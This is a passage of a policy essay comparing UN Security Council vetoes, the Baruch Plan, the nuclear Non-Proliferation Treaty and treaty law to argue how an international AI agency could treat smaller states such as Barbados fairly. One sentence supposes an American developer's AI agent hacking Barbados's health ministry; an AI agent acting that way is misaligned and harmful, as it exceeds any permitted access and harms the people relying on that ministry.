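Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can defeat a non-procedural decision by voting against it. Abstaining does not count as a veto. Every decision therefore needs the support of at least four elected members, and any seven elected members can block a decision by withholding their votes. Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, including sanctions. The General Assembly can only make recommendations on peace and security.

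Changing the Security Council's veto rules requires an amendment to the UN Charter. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly must adopt the amendment, and two-thirds of UN members must ratify it, including all five permanent members. One permanent member could therefore keep the veto by not ratifying, even if all 188 states without a veto wanted to abolish it.

### San Francisco, 1945

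The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945. That spring, fifty states met in San Francisco to write the Charter, and H. V. Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs, led the resistance to the veto. He accepted that nobody could make a great power fight against its will, so he was willing to let the five permanent members veto sanctions and the use of force. He objected to the veto over peaceful settlement. Dee's *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter* quotes him telling the press, "What we object to is a veto on a talking match." One great power with no part in a dispute could stop the Council from helping to settle it, even if both sides and the rest of the Council wanted help.

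Evatt also objected that the great powers would have a "right of veto in perpetuity", because each could block amendments. He proposed that an amendment pass if two successive Assemblies approved it by a two-thirds majority and three of the five great powers agreed.

Many delegations shared Evatt's view of peaceful settlement. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to Australia's acting prime minister, listed fourteen that had strongly supported it in committee and nine that had opposed it. But when the committee voted in June, the amendment got only ten votes. Twenty delegations voted against it, fifteen abstained and five were absent, Evatt reported minutes later. Canada and Belgium, which had supported him in the debate, abstained.

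The great powers had made clear that defeating the veto would mean losing the Charter. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), the American senator Tom Connally told the doubters they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy of the draft. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, had predicted the result: "under great pressure most countries will yield and hope for improvement in the future". He added that the veto over amendments made improvement difficult.

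Smaller states won some concessions in return for signing the Charter. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Makin*, counted 26 of Australia's 38 proposals as adopted in full, adopted in principle or made unnecessary by other changes. The one he thought most vital let the Assembly discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations about it. The great powers had wanted to confine the Assembly to generalities. They also promised that the veto would not stop the Council from discussing a dispute. But Dee concludes that Evatt won none of the changes he sought to the veto. Smaller states signed because the great powers offered them this organisation or none, so it is unclear how much their consent was worth.

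### Blocking, shielding and preventing reform

A veto leaves things as they were, so its effect on an outsider depends on what happens when the Council does nothing. A veto of sanctions protects the country they target. Vetoing new help leaves people unprotected, but it doesn't give the vetoing state a new way to interfere with them.

A veto does give its holder power over a state that needs the Council's approval. A country can't join the UN without the Council's recommendation, and 37 of the 96 vetoes that the Soviet Union cast during the Cold War blocked applicants. China vetoed Bangladesh's application in 1972. A veto also gives power over people who depend on a Council decision that has to be renewed. In July 2022 and July 2023, Russia vetoed drafts that would have renewed cross-border UN aid deliveries to Syria.

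A single veto can both protect people and expose them. In October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft resolution on Western Sahara that called autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the only feasible solution. Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* reports that the Polisario Front, which represents the territory's Sahrawi people, had called the draft "extremely dangerous". The veto spared the Front that resolution. But a Russian draft to extend the UN's peacekeeping mission got only three votes, so the mission closed the next day, after 35 years, instead of the following April as under the American draft.

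A more serious problem is that permanent members can use the veto to shield themselves. In December 1989 the United States, Britain and France vetoed a resolution condemning the American invasion of Panama. The United States dominated Panama through its army rather than through the Charter, and a Council without vetoes could hardly have driven that army out. But the veto removed one of the few available checks on that domination. It also made the law one-sided, because the Council could order sanctions against Panama but could not order them against the United States without American consent.

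Permanent members extend this protection to their friends. The same three countries jointly vetoed ten draft resolutions on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia between 1974 and 1981, and the United States has used its veto most often on behalf of Israel. A smaller state therefore has a reason to seek a permanent member as its patron and to stay on good terms with it.

As a partial remedy, Article 27 of the Charter also requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement. Security Council Report cites eight cases between 1946 and 1951 in which members abstained as required, and a scholar's count of 16 between 1952 and 1990 in which they did not. Members have rarely obeyed the rule since 1960. A recusal rule has little effect if the members it restrains also decide whether it applies.

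The permanent members dominate other states most clearly through their power to block reform. Other states must obey the Council, but under Article 108 of the UN Charter any permanent member can stop them from changing the terms on which they obey, however many of them agree. In practice this veto has been slightly weaker than the rule implies. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four had ratified the change by 1965. A large majority can evidently put pressure on the permanent members, at least for a change that leaves their vetoes intact.

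### When the Council legislates for everyone

The Council mostly deals with particular conflicts, but it has sometimes made general law. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373, which required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. Several of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified by the time of the attacks. All the others had to carry out much of it anyway. The resolution did not define terrorism, and some governments passed broad laws that they used against their critics.

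Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The permanent members worked on the text among themselves for months before showing it to the ten elected members. Dozens of states then spoke at an open debate. Pakistan, an elected member with nuclear weapons, doubted that a council in which five nuclear powers held vetoes was the right body to oversee the matter. India, which had no seat, said it would not accept laws prescribed from outside. The Council, including Pakistan, adopted the resolution unanimously.

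These resolutions are the closest precedent for binding AI rules made by a council. A similar resolution could require every state to register large computing clusters, ban unlicensed training above a threshold and control the export of chips. The Council has debated AI but has not tried this. Unlike a treaty, such a resolution would bind Barbados without its ratification. Courts have sometimes reviewed how governments apply Council sanctions, but the Council does not need a court's approval to legislate.

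In practice the two resolutions were less oppressive than this sounds. Each state wrote its own laws, and neither resolution set automatic penalties for delay. For Caribbean governments with few weapons specialists, the main burden of Resolution 1540 was drafting and reporting, and they later shared a regional programme to help with it. The Council's elected members also had real votes, whereas the draft superintelligence treaty would let two governments amend the rules for everyone, with no elected members involved.

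The veto becomes more dangerous once the Council has adopted a measure with no end date, because only another resolution can repeal it and any permanent member can block that resolution. The American lawyer David Caron called this the reverse veto in 1993. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990. From the mid-1990s, France and Russia wanted to loosen them, but the United States and Britain could keep them in force, and most lasted until 2003. An AI council with the same veto could suspend a hospital's AI model by a large majority, and a single veto-holding member could then keep it suspended.

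The drafters of an agreement can decide whether a veto can block sanctions. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not veto their return, and Britain, France and Germany brought them back in September 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections. But Russia and China could still veto a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, and they did so a year later, although the draft had 11 votes in favour (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*).

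### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed that all states with a veto give it up on one subject, the punishment of countries that violated atomic controls. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an international authority to control all atomic work that could lead to weapons, from uranium mines to reactors. Inspectors would check for secret work. Once the system was running, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of those it had.

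The Baruch Plan looks fairer than the Charter, because it would have exposed a great power to punishment like any other state. The Soviet Union still refused it. It would have had to open its territory to inspectors, let an international authority control part of its industry, and give up its own bomb programme while the Americans still had their bombs. The United States could also count on a majority in almost any UN body in 1946, so losing the veto would have hurt the Soviet Union far more. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and keep the veto.

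Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin wanted a bomb. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original American proposals, thought Baruch's fight over the veto was unnecessary, because if a country seized the authority's plants, the others would be warned and could respond whatever the voting rule was.

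The Soviet Union was objecting to being liable to punishment by a body it did not control, which every state without a permanent seat had accepted a year earlier. Without a veto, the majority can overrule any state, but this helps a smaller state only if the majority is more than one leading power and its allies. In Belfield's proposed AI agency, American allies would probably be the majority, and China would have much the same reasons to refuse as the Soviet Union had.

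### Would the great powers stay out or fight?

Defenders of the veto usually argue that without it, the great powers would refuse to join the UN, or the UN would end up at war with one of them. The history of the League of Nations gives this argument mixed support. The League's Council generally needed unanimity, so the United States would have had a veto, but it stayed out anyway. In 1933 the League's Assembly condemned Japan's conquest of Manchuria in a vote that Japan could not block, and Japan then left.

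The Korean War is a better test. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council because the Nationalist government still held China's seat. In its absence the Council recommended that UN members help South Korea resist an invasion by the North, a Soviet ally. The Soviet Union did not leave the UN in response. It ended its boycott in August and went back to using its veto. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea, but neither government let this become open war. The case is limited because the Soviet Union could have prevented the defeat by turning up, but a great power did put up with a decision it would certainly have vetoed.

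The veto lets a permanent member block the UN from ordering action against it or its allies, but does not stop that member from attacking another country. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's authorisation because its members expected a Russian veto, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The great powers have avoided another world war since 1945, but nuclear weapons explain that at least as well as the veto does.

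So the defence justifies a narrow veto, under which a great power could refuse to fight and block the use of force against itself. It is a much weaker justification for vetoes over new members, mediation or amendments. Evatt's proposal on peaceful settlement would have left the great powers their veto over force, but they still said they would not sign a Charter that included it. They may have been bluffing, but smaller states could not test that without risking a refusal.

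The United States and China may well insist that an international AI body give them a veto over penalties against themselves, and an agreement without them would do little about frontier AI. But whether a Barbadian hospital may use a model has no obvious connection to their security. If they threatened to stay out unless they controlled such decisions too, smaller states would have good reason to doubt the threat and refuse.

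### A debate after every veto

In April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine, the UN General Assembly adopted a proposal by Liechtenstein and others to make the use of the veto more public. The resolution, *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022), requires a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly takes up the matter in an emergency session. The state that cast the veto may speak first but does not have to explain itself. Security Council Report found in March 2026 that every vetoing state had chosen to speak.

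United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), updated in August 2026, lists 20 vetoes since the resolution, counting a joint veto once. Fourteen led to debates, none of which produced a resolution, and six went to emergency sessions. The Assembly has since debated the Iran veto, on 1 October, and began debating the Western Sahara veto on 10 November. That debate was due to resume on 23 November, according to *Sáhara Occidental* (Observer, 2026).

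It is hard to find a clear effect of the General Assembly debates on the permanent members. They vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. The number of vetoes fell from eight in 2024 to four in 2025, but with figures this small, the debates may have had nothing to do with it. Denmark suggested that the elected members, by speaking together, had helped to restore aid deliveries to Syria after the veto of July 2022. That may be right, but the Council agreed to restore them nine days before the Assembly met, so the debate itself can't have been the cause.

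The Assembly achieves more when it can set something up without the great power's cooperation. In November 2022 an emergency session recommended a register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe created one six months later. A debate alone lets smaller states be heard but gives them no power to change the decision, so it doesn't pass the challenge test. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded in October that the initiative "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action".

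### A veto in an AI body

Suppose the United States, China and three other powers each had a veto in an international AI agency. Any of the five could then stop the agency from suspending the Barbadian hospitals' model, but could also stop it from licensing a new model for them.

A veto could not make an American company supply a model. It also would not help Barbados if an American developer's AI agent hacked its health ministry and the United States blocked the inquiry. Barbados would then be roughly where it is today, since no international body can currently order such an inquiry. It would be worse off if the treaty had also taken away its other responses, for example by forbidding members to restrict a developer that the agency had approved. A treaty that lets great powers shield their own companies should at least leave other states free to protect themselves.

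The Council's experience with Iraq suggests a further safeguard. Each suspension could expire after a set period, such as ninety days, unless the agency voted to renew it, so one member could end a suspension but could not prolong it alone. The same rule would be riskier for a ban on dangerous training, because a government that wanted to race could end the ban by blocking its renewal. The ban could instead continue until the members voted to end it, while suspensions of particular users would still expire.

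## What does the nuclear nonproliferation regime show?

The five states with a Security Council veto are also the five that the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Under the treaty, nearly every other state forgoes the weapons these five keep and accepts inspections, in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The treaty has probably made most non-nuclear states safer, especially from one another, but these states have found almost no way to make the five keep their side of the bargain.

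### The bargain, article by article

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, divides the parties into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested by then, China most recently, in October 1964. No country can become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty through anything it does after that date. India, which held its first test in 1974, could therefore join the treaty only by giving up its weapons.

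| Article | Duty | Who owes it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others get them | The five | No named body |
| II | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons | All other parties | IAEA inspectors |
| III | To accept inspection of all civil nuclear material | All other parties | IAEA inspectors |
| IV | To share civil nuclear technology | All parties able to | No named body |
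| VI | To negotiate in good faith on disarmament | All parties | No named body |

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty calls civil nuclear energy an "inalienable right", but no supplier has to sell any particular country a reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does help poorer members with radiotherapy and crop research. Article V promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. The idea came to nothing, so those states never received the promised benefits. Governments that accept limits on AI in exchange for a share of its future benefits would also risk never receiving them.

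Article VI has no deadline for disarmament and no measure of progress. Adding either would require an amendment, which needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. However, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so the five also can't impose new duties on anyone. When the IAEA wanted stricter inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, it had to ask each state to accept a separate protocol. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, two governments could have imposed stricter inspections on every party.

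### Seats for the technically advanced

The IAEA's Board oversees the inspections and can report a state to the Security Council. Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board gives seats to the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" and to the most advanced member in any of eight regions that has none of the ten. In practice, this fills 13 seats. The General Conference, where every member has one vote, elects the other 22 Board members for two-year terms.

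Smaller states objected to reserved seats from the start. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew's (2026) history of the Board, Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status" during the negotiations of 1955 and 1956, and India warned that domination by a few industrial countries would create a colonial situation. India then took a reserved seat as the most advanced member in South Asia. The same rule gave a seat to apartheid South Africa, which kept it until 1977.

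African states had trouble winning even elected seats. The General Conference failed to elect an African candidate in 1961 and 1962, so the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote. Some members called this second-class membership. An amendment added two elected seats in 1963. In 1999 the General Conference approved enlarging the Board from 35 members to 43, but Mayhew notes that this has not taken effect. To take effect, the change needs acceptance by two-thirds of the agency's members. The Board and the General Conference must also each approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list that places every member in a region.

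Even so, the Board treats smaller states better than the Security Council does. Nobody has a veto, most decisions need only a simple majority, and the reserved seats don't make up a majority. In June 2025 the Board passed a resolution that found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, although Russia and China voted against it. An AI agency built this way would give the United States and China permanent influence without letting them run it alone. A small state such as Barbados would still have to compete for an elected seat and could go many years without one.

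### "Nuclear apartheid"

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests in the essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He asks why India's weapons should be dangerous if those of the five recognized nuclear powers increase security. Western governments insist that deterrence works for them, and he sees no reason why it should fail in Asia.

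Singh also points out that many states without a bomb have an ally with one. By his account, American, Russian or other nuclear protection covers most of the northern hemisphere, while Africa and southern Asia have none. He accuses China of helping Pakistan's weapons programme, which Article I forbids, and says China suffered no penalty for it.

His criticism of the cut-off date is hard to answer. A rule that barred unstable or aggressive governments from having nuclear weapons would at least be based on a reason that applied to everyone. The 1967 date depends only on who had tested by then. But "apartheid" overstates the comparison, because India refused the treaty, whereas black South Africans could not opt out of the system that ruled them.

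Singh's remedy is less persuasive than his criticism. He says India wants either disarmament for all or equal security for all, but its nuclear tests moved it into the privileged class without abolishing that class. A writer in the regional magazine Himal Southasian mocked the idea of fighting nuclear apartheid with an "anti-imperialist" bomb. Barbados could not follow India's example with either nuclear weapons or frontier AI.

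### How the other states lost their leverage

Article X of the treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The non-nuclear states had their best chance to put pressure on the five nuclear states at this conference, in 1995. They could have extended the treaty for ten years and made the next extension depend on progress towards disarmament.

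Instead, on 11 May 1995, the parties extended it indefinitely, without a vote because a majority clearly supported it. In return, the non-nuclear states got stronger review conferences, a list of disarmament aims, and a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. None of these was a legal condition of the extension. In 1996 states finished a treaty banning nuclear tests, as the list had asked, but it has never entered into force and still needs ratification by countries including the United States and China. In 2015 the United States blocked a review conference's final document over plans for a meeting on the Middle East zone (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

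Singh thought the extension had legitimised the five arsenals for ever. It certainly meant that the other states could no longer bargain by threatening to let the treaty lapse, though that threat was perhaps weaker than he supposed. The five could doubt that the others would carry it out, because a lapse would have freed the others' neighbours to build bombs, while the five would have kept the weapons they already had.

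In July 1996 the International Court of Justice gave the non-nuclear states a legal victory. In an advisory opinion that the General Assembly had requested, it held unanimously that states must pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations in good faith and conclude them. Article VI of the Nonproliferation Treaty mentions only pursuing them. But advisory opinions are not binding, and the Marshall Islands later tried and failed to enforce the duty in court.

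An exemption for India in 2008 weakened the bargain in another way. After India's test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 its members generally refused to supply any state outside the five that did not open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. In September 2008, at American urging, they exempted India. India could then buy reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons, in return for opening more of its civil reactors to inspection and repeating its promise not to test.

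Ireland, Austria and New Zealand resisted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India until the last days, but none of them used the veto that the group's consensus rule gave it. A reasonable argument for the exemption was that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before. Still, India had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and received much of what other countries had given up weapons to obtain. Washington wanted India as a partner. Pakistan has not obtained the same terms. An AI agency that made such exceptions would give smaller states one more reason to seek a great power's favour.

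In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021. It bans nuclear weapons for all its members and drops the NPT's division between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. But it binds only the states that join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Even a large majority of states therefore cannot impose an equal rule on great powers that reject it.

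### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. Their latest conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his last draft forward for adoption because he saw no consensus.

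The immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it, and Iran refused. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. American aircraft had bombed some of these sites in June 2025, and a wider war had begun in February 2026. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade and had not let inspectors into the bombed sites.

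Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes the outcome as a deadlock over a single regional issue, like those of 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also names Iran as the main cause, but adds that the talks might have failed over another dispute anyway and that the five nuclear-weapon states resisted serious discussion of disarmament. *The 11th NPT Review Conference (2026) Was Doomed to Fail*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, emphasises the inequalities built into the treaty.

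Goodman may well be right about why the conference failed. We can learn more about the five from the draft itself, because it would have required little of them even if everyone had accepted it. An early version stressed the urgency of disarmament, called for a successor to New START (the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals), and affirmed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The final version dropped all three passages and called only for "constructive dialogue".

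Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments. They did so while Russia was at war in Ukraine and Washington was accusing China of a secret nuclear test. Like the three protectors of Kraków, they were rivals who agreed about their shared privilege. They also seem to have weakened a duty to explain themselves. Earlier drafts would have required them to present reports in an interactive session in every review cycle. Elbahtimy notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the last draft required the presentations only in the next cycle, in a "private plenary" with no requirement for discussion.

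The other states kept a passage supporting the test-ban treaty in the draft after the United States tried to delete it, but the passage lapsed with the rest of the draft. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found the parties divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and civil uses. They will not hold another review conference until 2031.

### Why nearly every state has stayed

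The push for the NPT came partly from a small state. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, campaigned from 1958 for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for one. Ireland was later the first state to ratify the treaty. Support was broad when the Assembly endorsed the text in 1968, but the IAEA's record of the vote lists four states against and 21 abstaining, including India, Brazil and France.

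A non-nuclear state gains a good deal from its neighbours' restraint. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty is only part of the reason, since bombs are expensive and some allies chose to do without them because they had American protection. But inspections make restraint easier, because a government has less reason to start a bomb programme if it can see that its neighbour doesn't have one.

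These gains matter on the republican account too. The five had nuclear weapons before the treaty existed and would have kept them without it. The treaty left their power in place, but it probably stopped other states from gaining the same power over their neighbours. If twenty more states had built nuclear weapons, many countries would have faced a nuclear-armed neighbour as well as the distant great powers.

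Smaller states have also made regional agreements, which Article VII allows. In 1967 Latin American governments had already signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from their region and now covers Barbados. All five nuclear-weapon states later ratified a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. Some attached reservations, and no court could stop a nuclear-weapon state from breaking the promise. Still, the promise is more definite than anything in Article VI, and smaller states got it by acting together.

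The NPT has 191 parties, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006 and has been under UN sanctions ever since. Its example gives others a reason to stay in the treaty, so some may stay without approving of it. Yet most countries have no interest in the bomb and give up very little by joining. The world's stock of nuclear warheads also fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, mainly because Washington and Moscow made deals as the Cold War ended. However, New START expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

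### Chips, uranium and hospitals

Several heads of AI companies have pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Afina and Lewis argued early on against this in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). A bomb requires materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can detect in tiny traces, whereas AI is mainly software with countless ordinary uses, and people can copy open models freely. Afina and Lewis also saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. That claim is weaker now that developers and governments restrict some models for fear of serious cyberattacks, but their point about inspection does not depend on it.

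*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, and a few firms dominate their production. But smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make comparable ones, and better algorithms can get more from the chips a developer already has.

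This is a strong argument that chip controls will not hold back China indefinitely. It is weaker for the health ministry that wants 500 chips, because its country has no chip industry and a public hospital can hardly buy from smugglers. A cartel could therefore fail against the rival it was meant to stop and still work well against countries that threaten nobody. Those countries would bear the burden of the controls and get little of the security.

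Nuclear technology also differs from AI in how much other countries need it. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. Barbados has no reactors or nuclear weapons, and its hospitals function without them. A state that went without advanced AI for decades might fall behind in medicine, banking and much else. The power to withhold AI would therefore give its holders far more influence over everyday life than the NPT gives the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes.

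Civil and military uses are also easier to separate in the nuclear case. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons generally use about 90 per cent, and an inspector can measure the difference. No similar measurement works for an AI model, because one that finds software flaws for a hospital to repair will also find them for an attacker. An AI treaty could copy Article IV's right to civil technology, but officials would have to decide many cases by judgement, which would give them more discretion over what the hospital could use.

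AI is the easier case in another respect. Horowitz and Kahn argue that having a bomb makes an enormous difference, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Last year's model may do most of what a hospital needs, so a limit at the frontier would hurt smaller states less than the nuclear comparison suggests, provided that they could keep and run older models. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might change this by giving its first builder a lasting lead. The gap between insiders and outsiders could then be as sharp as the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states under the NPT, and affect far more of ordinary life.

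### Making the privilege expire

An AI treaty should not use a cutoff date to decide which states get special rights. If it reserved frontier development for states whose companies had trained a frontier model before 2027, it would repeat Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Belfield's proposal avoids this, because any state that met the agency's standards could keep buying chips. The IAEA Board seats reserved for the most advanced countries can also pass to other countries as they develop, though the outgoing Board decides which countries qualify. An AI agency should give that decision to someone who does not hold a reserved seat.

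The superintelligence treaty should also make special powers lapse unless the other parties renew them. The 1995 conference on the nuclear nonproliferation treaty was a poor version of this, because the parties could only refuse to extend the whole treaty. A better clause would end only the special powers. For example, the United States and China might run the superintelligence treaty's Executive Council for ten years. After that, the training limits and inspections would continue, but the power to amend them would pass to an elected board unless two-thirds of the other parties voted to keep the old Council. Those parties could then vote no without losing the protection of the limits and inspections.

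The two governments might well refuse such a clause. The United States accepted something like it in Intelsat, but it expected to lose its lead in satellites. The clause is most useful if the other states insist on it before they sign, because the NPT's parties found in later reviews that they had little left to offer in exchange.

### Duties that someone can check

Under the NPT, non-nuclear states' duties are enforced through inspections, an IAEA Board that can find a state in breach, and referral to the Security Council. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states' duty to pursue disarmament negotiations in "good faith" has no similar enforcement. An AI treaty should enforce the leading states' duties in the same way as everyone else's, including through inspections of their own data centres and deadlines for action. A promise to supply 10,000 chips a year to poorer countries is much easier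 to check than a promise to share the benefits of AI.

The penalty for breaking such a promise would make the world more dangerous if every missed delivery released the other parties from the limits on training. It would be safer for a leading state to lose its vote until it delivered, or to forfeit money it had deposited in advance.

Smaller states would be safer still if they did not have to rely on penalties. The IAEA's statute lets members deposit nuclear material with the agency for others to use. Since 2019 the agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails for political or other non-technical reasons. A country must meet published conditions, including good standing with the inspectors, but it does not need the consent of the supplier that cut it off. An AI agency could hold chips and copies of the AI models that hospitals use on similar terms.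 It would have to replace them every few years as they went out of date, and store them outside the states most likely to cut off supplies.

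## Does consent make an unequal treaty legitimate?

Almost every country without nuclear weapons has signed a treaty that lets five others keep theirs. If smaller states signed an unequal AI treaty in the same way, its defenders could argue as follows:

1. Each state is free to refuse, and a treaty puts no duties on a state that stays out.
2. The states that join do so willingly.
3. A state that willingly accepts unequal terms cannot complain that they are unequal.

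On this argument, any power a council had over Barbados would be Barbados's own choice. The claim about refusal has considerable legal support. But a state can sign a treaty willingly and still be worse off than if the treaty had never existed, and a contract can put one party in the other's power even when both wanted the contract.

### The Treaty of Nanjing

In August 1842 a British fleet lay in the Yangtze off Nanjing, ready to attack the city. Chinese envoys boarded HMS Cornwallis and signed a treaty that ended the First Opium War. China ceded Hong Kong Island, opened five ports to British trade and promised 21 million silver dollars, partly to pay for opium its officials had destroyed. Britain made no comparable concessions. Further agreements in 1843 exempted British subjects from Chinese criminal law and gave Britain any privilege China later granted another country. Chinese nationalists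 later called these and similar agreements the unequal treaties.

The envoys preferred the treaty to a bombardment, so in a limited sense they chose it. European lawyers of the time considered it binding. *The Nullity of Treaties Imposed by Unlawful Coercion, in Historical Perspective* (Yáñez-Barnuevo, 2022) traces how that doctrine changed during the twentieth century. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 renounced war as an instrument of policy, the UN Charter prohibited the threat or use of force, and a rule then developed that treaties imposed by unlawful force are void.

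The Treaty of Nanjing was faulty both because Britain obtained it by force and because its terms were one-sided. Modern law makes a treaty void if it was obtained by unlawful force, but no general rule makes one void because its terms are unequal.

### What the law protects

States settled most of the modern rules on treaties at a conference in Vienna in 1968 and 1969. Under Article 34 of the convention they adopted (*Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 requires consent to a duty to be express and in writing. An AI treaty between the United States and China therefore could not by itself oblige Barbados to report its computing clusters. A treaty rule can still bind outside states if it becomes customary law, which generally requires states to follow the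 rule widely and regard doing so as a legal duty.

Article 34 gives much less protection to the health ministry that wants 500 chips. A treaty that forbids its members to sell chips to outsiders puts a duty only on the sellers, so the ministry remains legally free to buy the chips even though nobody may sell them to it.

Article 52 voids any treaty procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the Charter's principles. This protection is stronger than the one against fraud, because a state that goes along with a treaty after discovering a fraud can lose the right to invoke the fraud, and the Convention has no such rule for force.

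The main dispute over this article at the conference was about economic pressure. Nineteen states, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America, proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that such a vague rule would let states escape treaties they had come to regret. The nineteen did not press their proposal to a vote, and the conference adopted a separate declaration instead. The declaration, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Declaration and Resolutions Adopted by the United Nations Conference* (1969), condemned the use of pressure "in any form, whether military, political, or economic", to coerce a state into a treaty. But the states put it in the conference's Final Act and not in the Convention, so a treaty obtained by economic pressure isn't void under Article 52.

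A year later, the United Nations' *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) recalled a duty to refrain from economic coercion aimed against a state's political independence. This duty is hard to enforce. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American measures against Nicaragua, including a trade embargo and a 90 per cent cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota. The court found that the embargo breached a trade treaty between the two countries, but it did not find that the economic measures broke the general rule against intervention.

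The Western objection was reasonable, since most trade agreements involve some economic pressure. Still, the resulting law protects Barbados against military threats but not against a threat to cut off its supply of chips.

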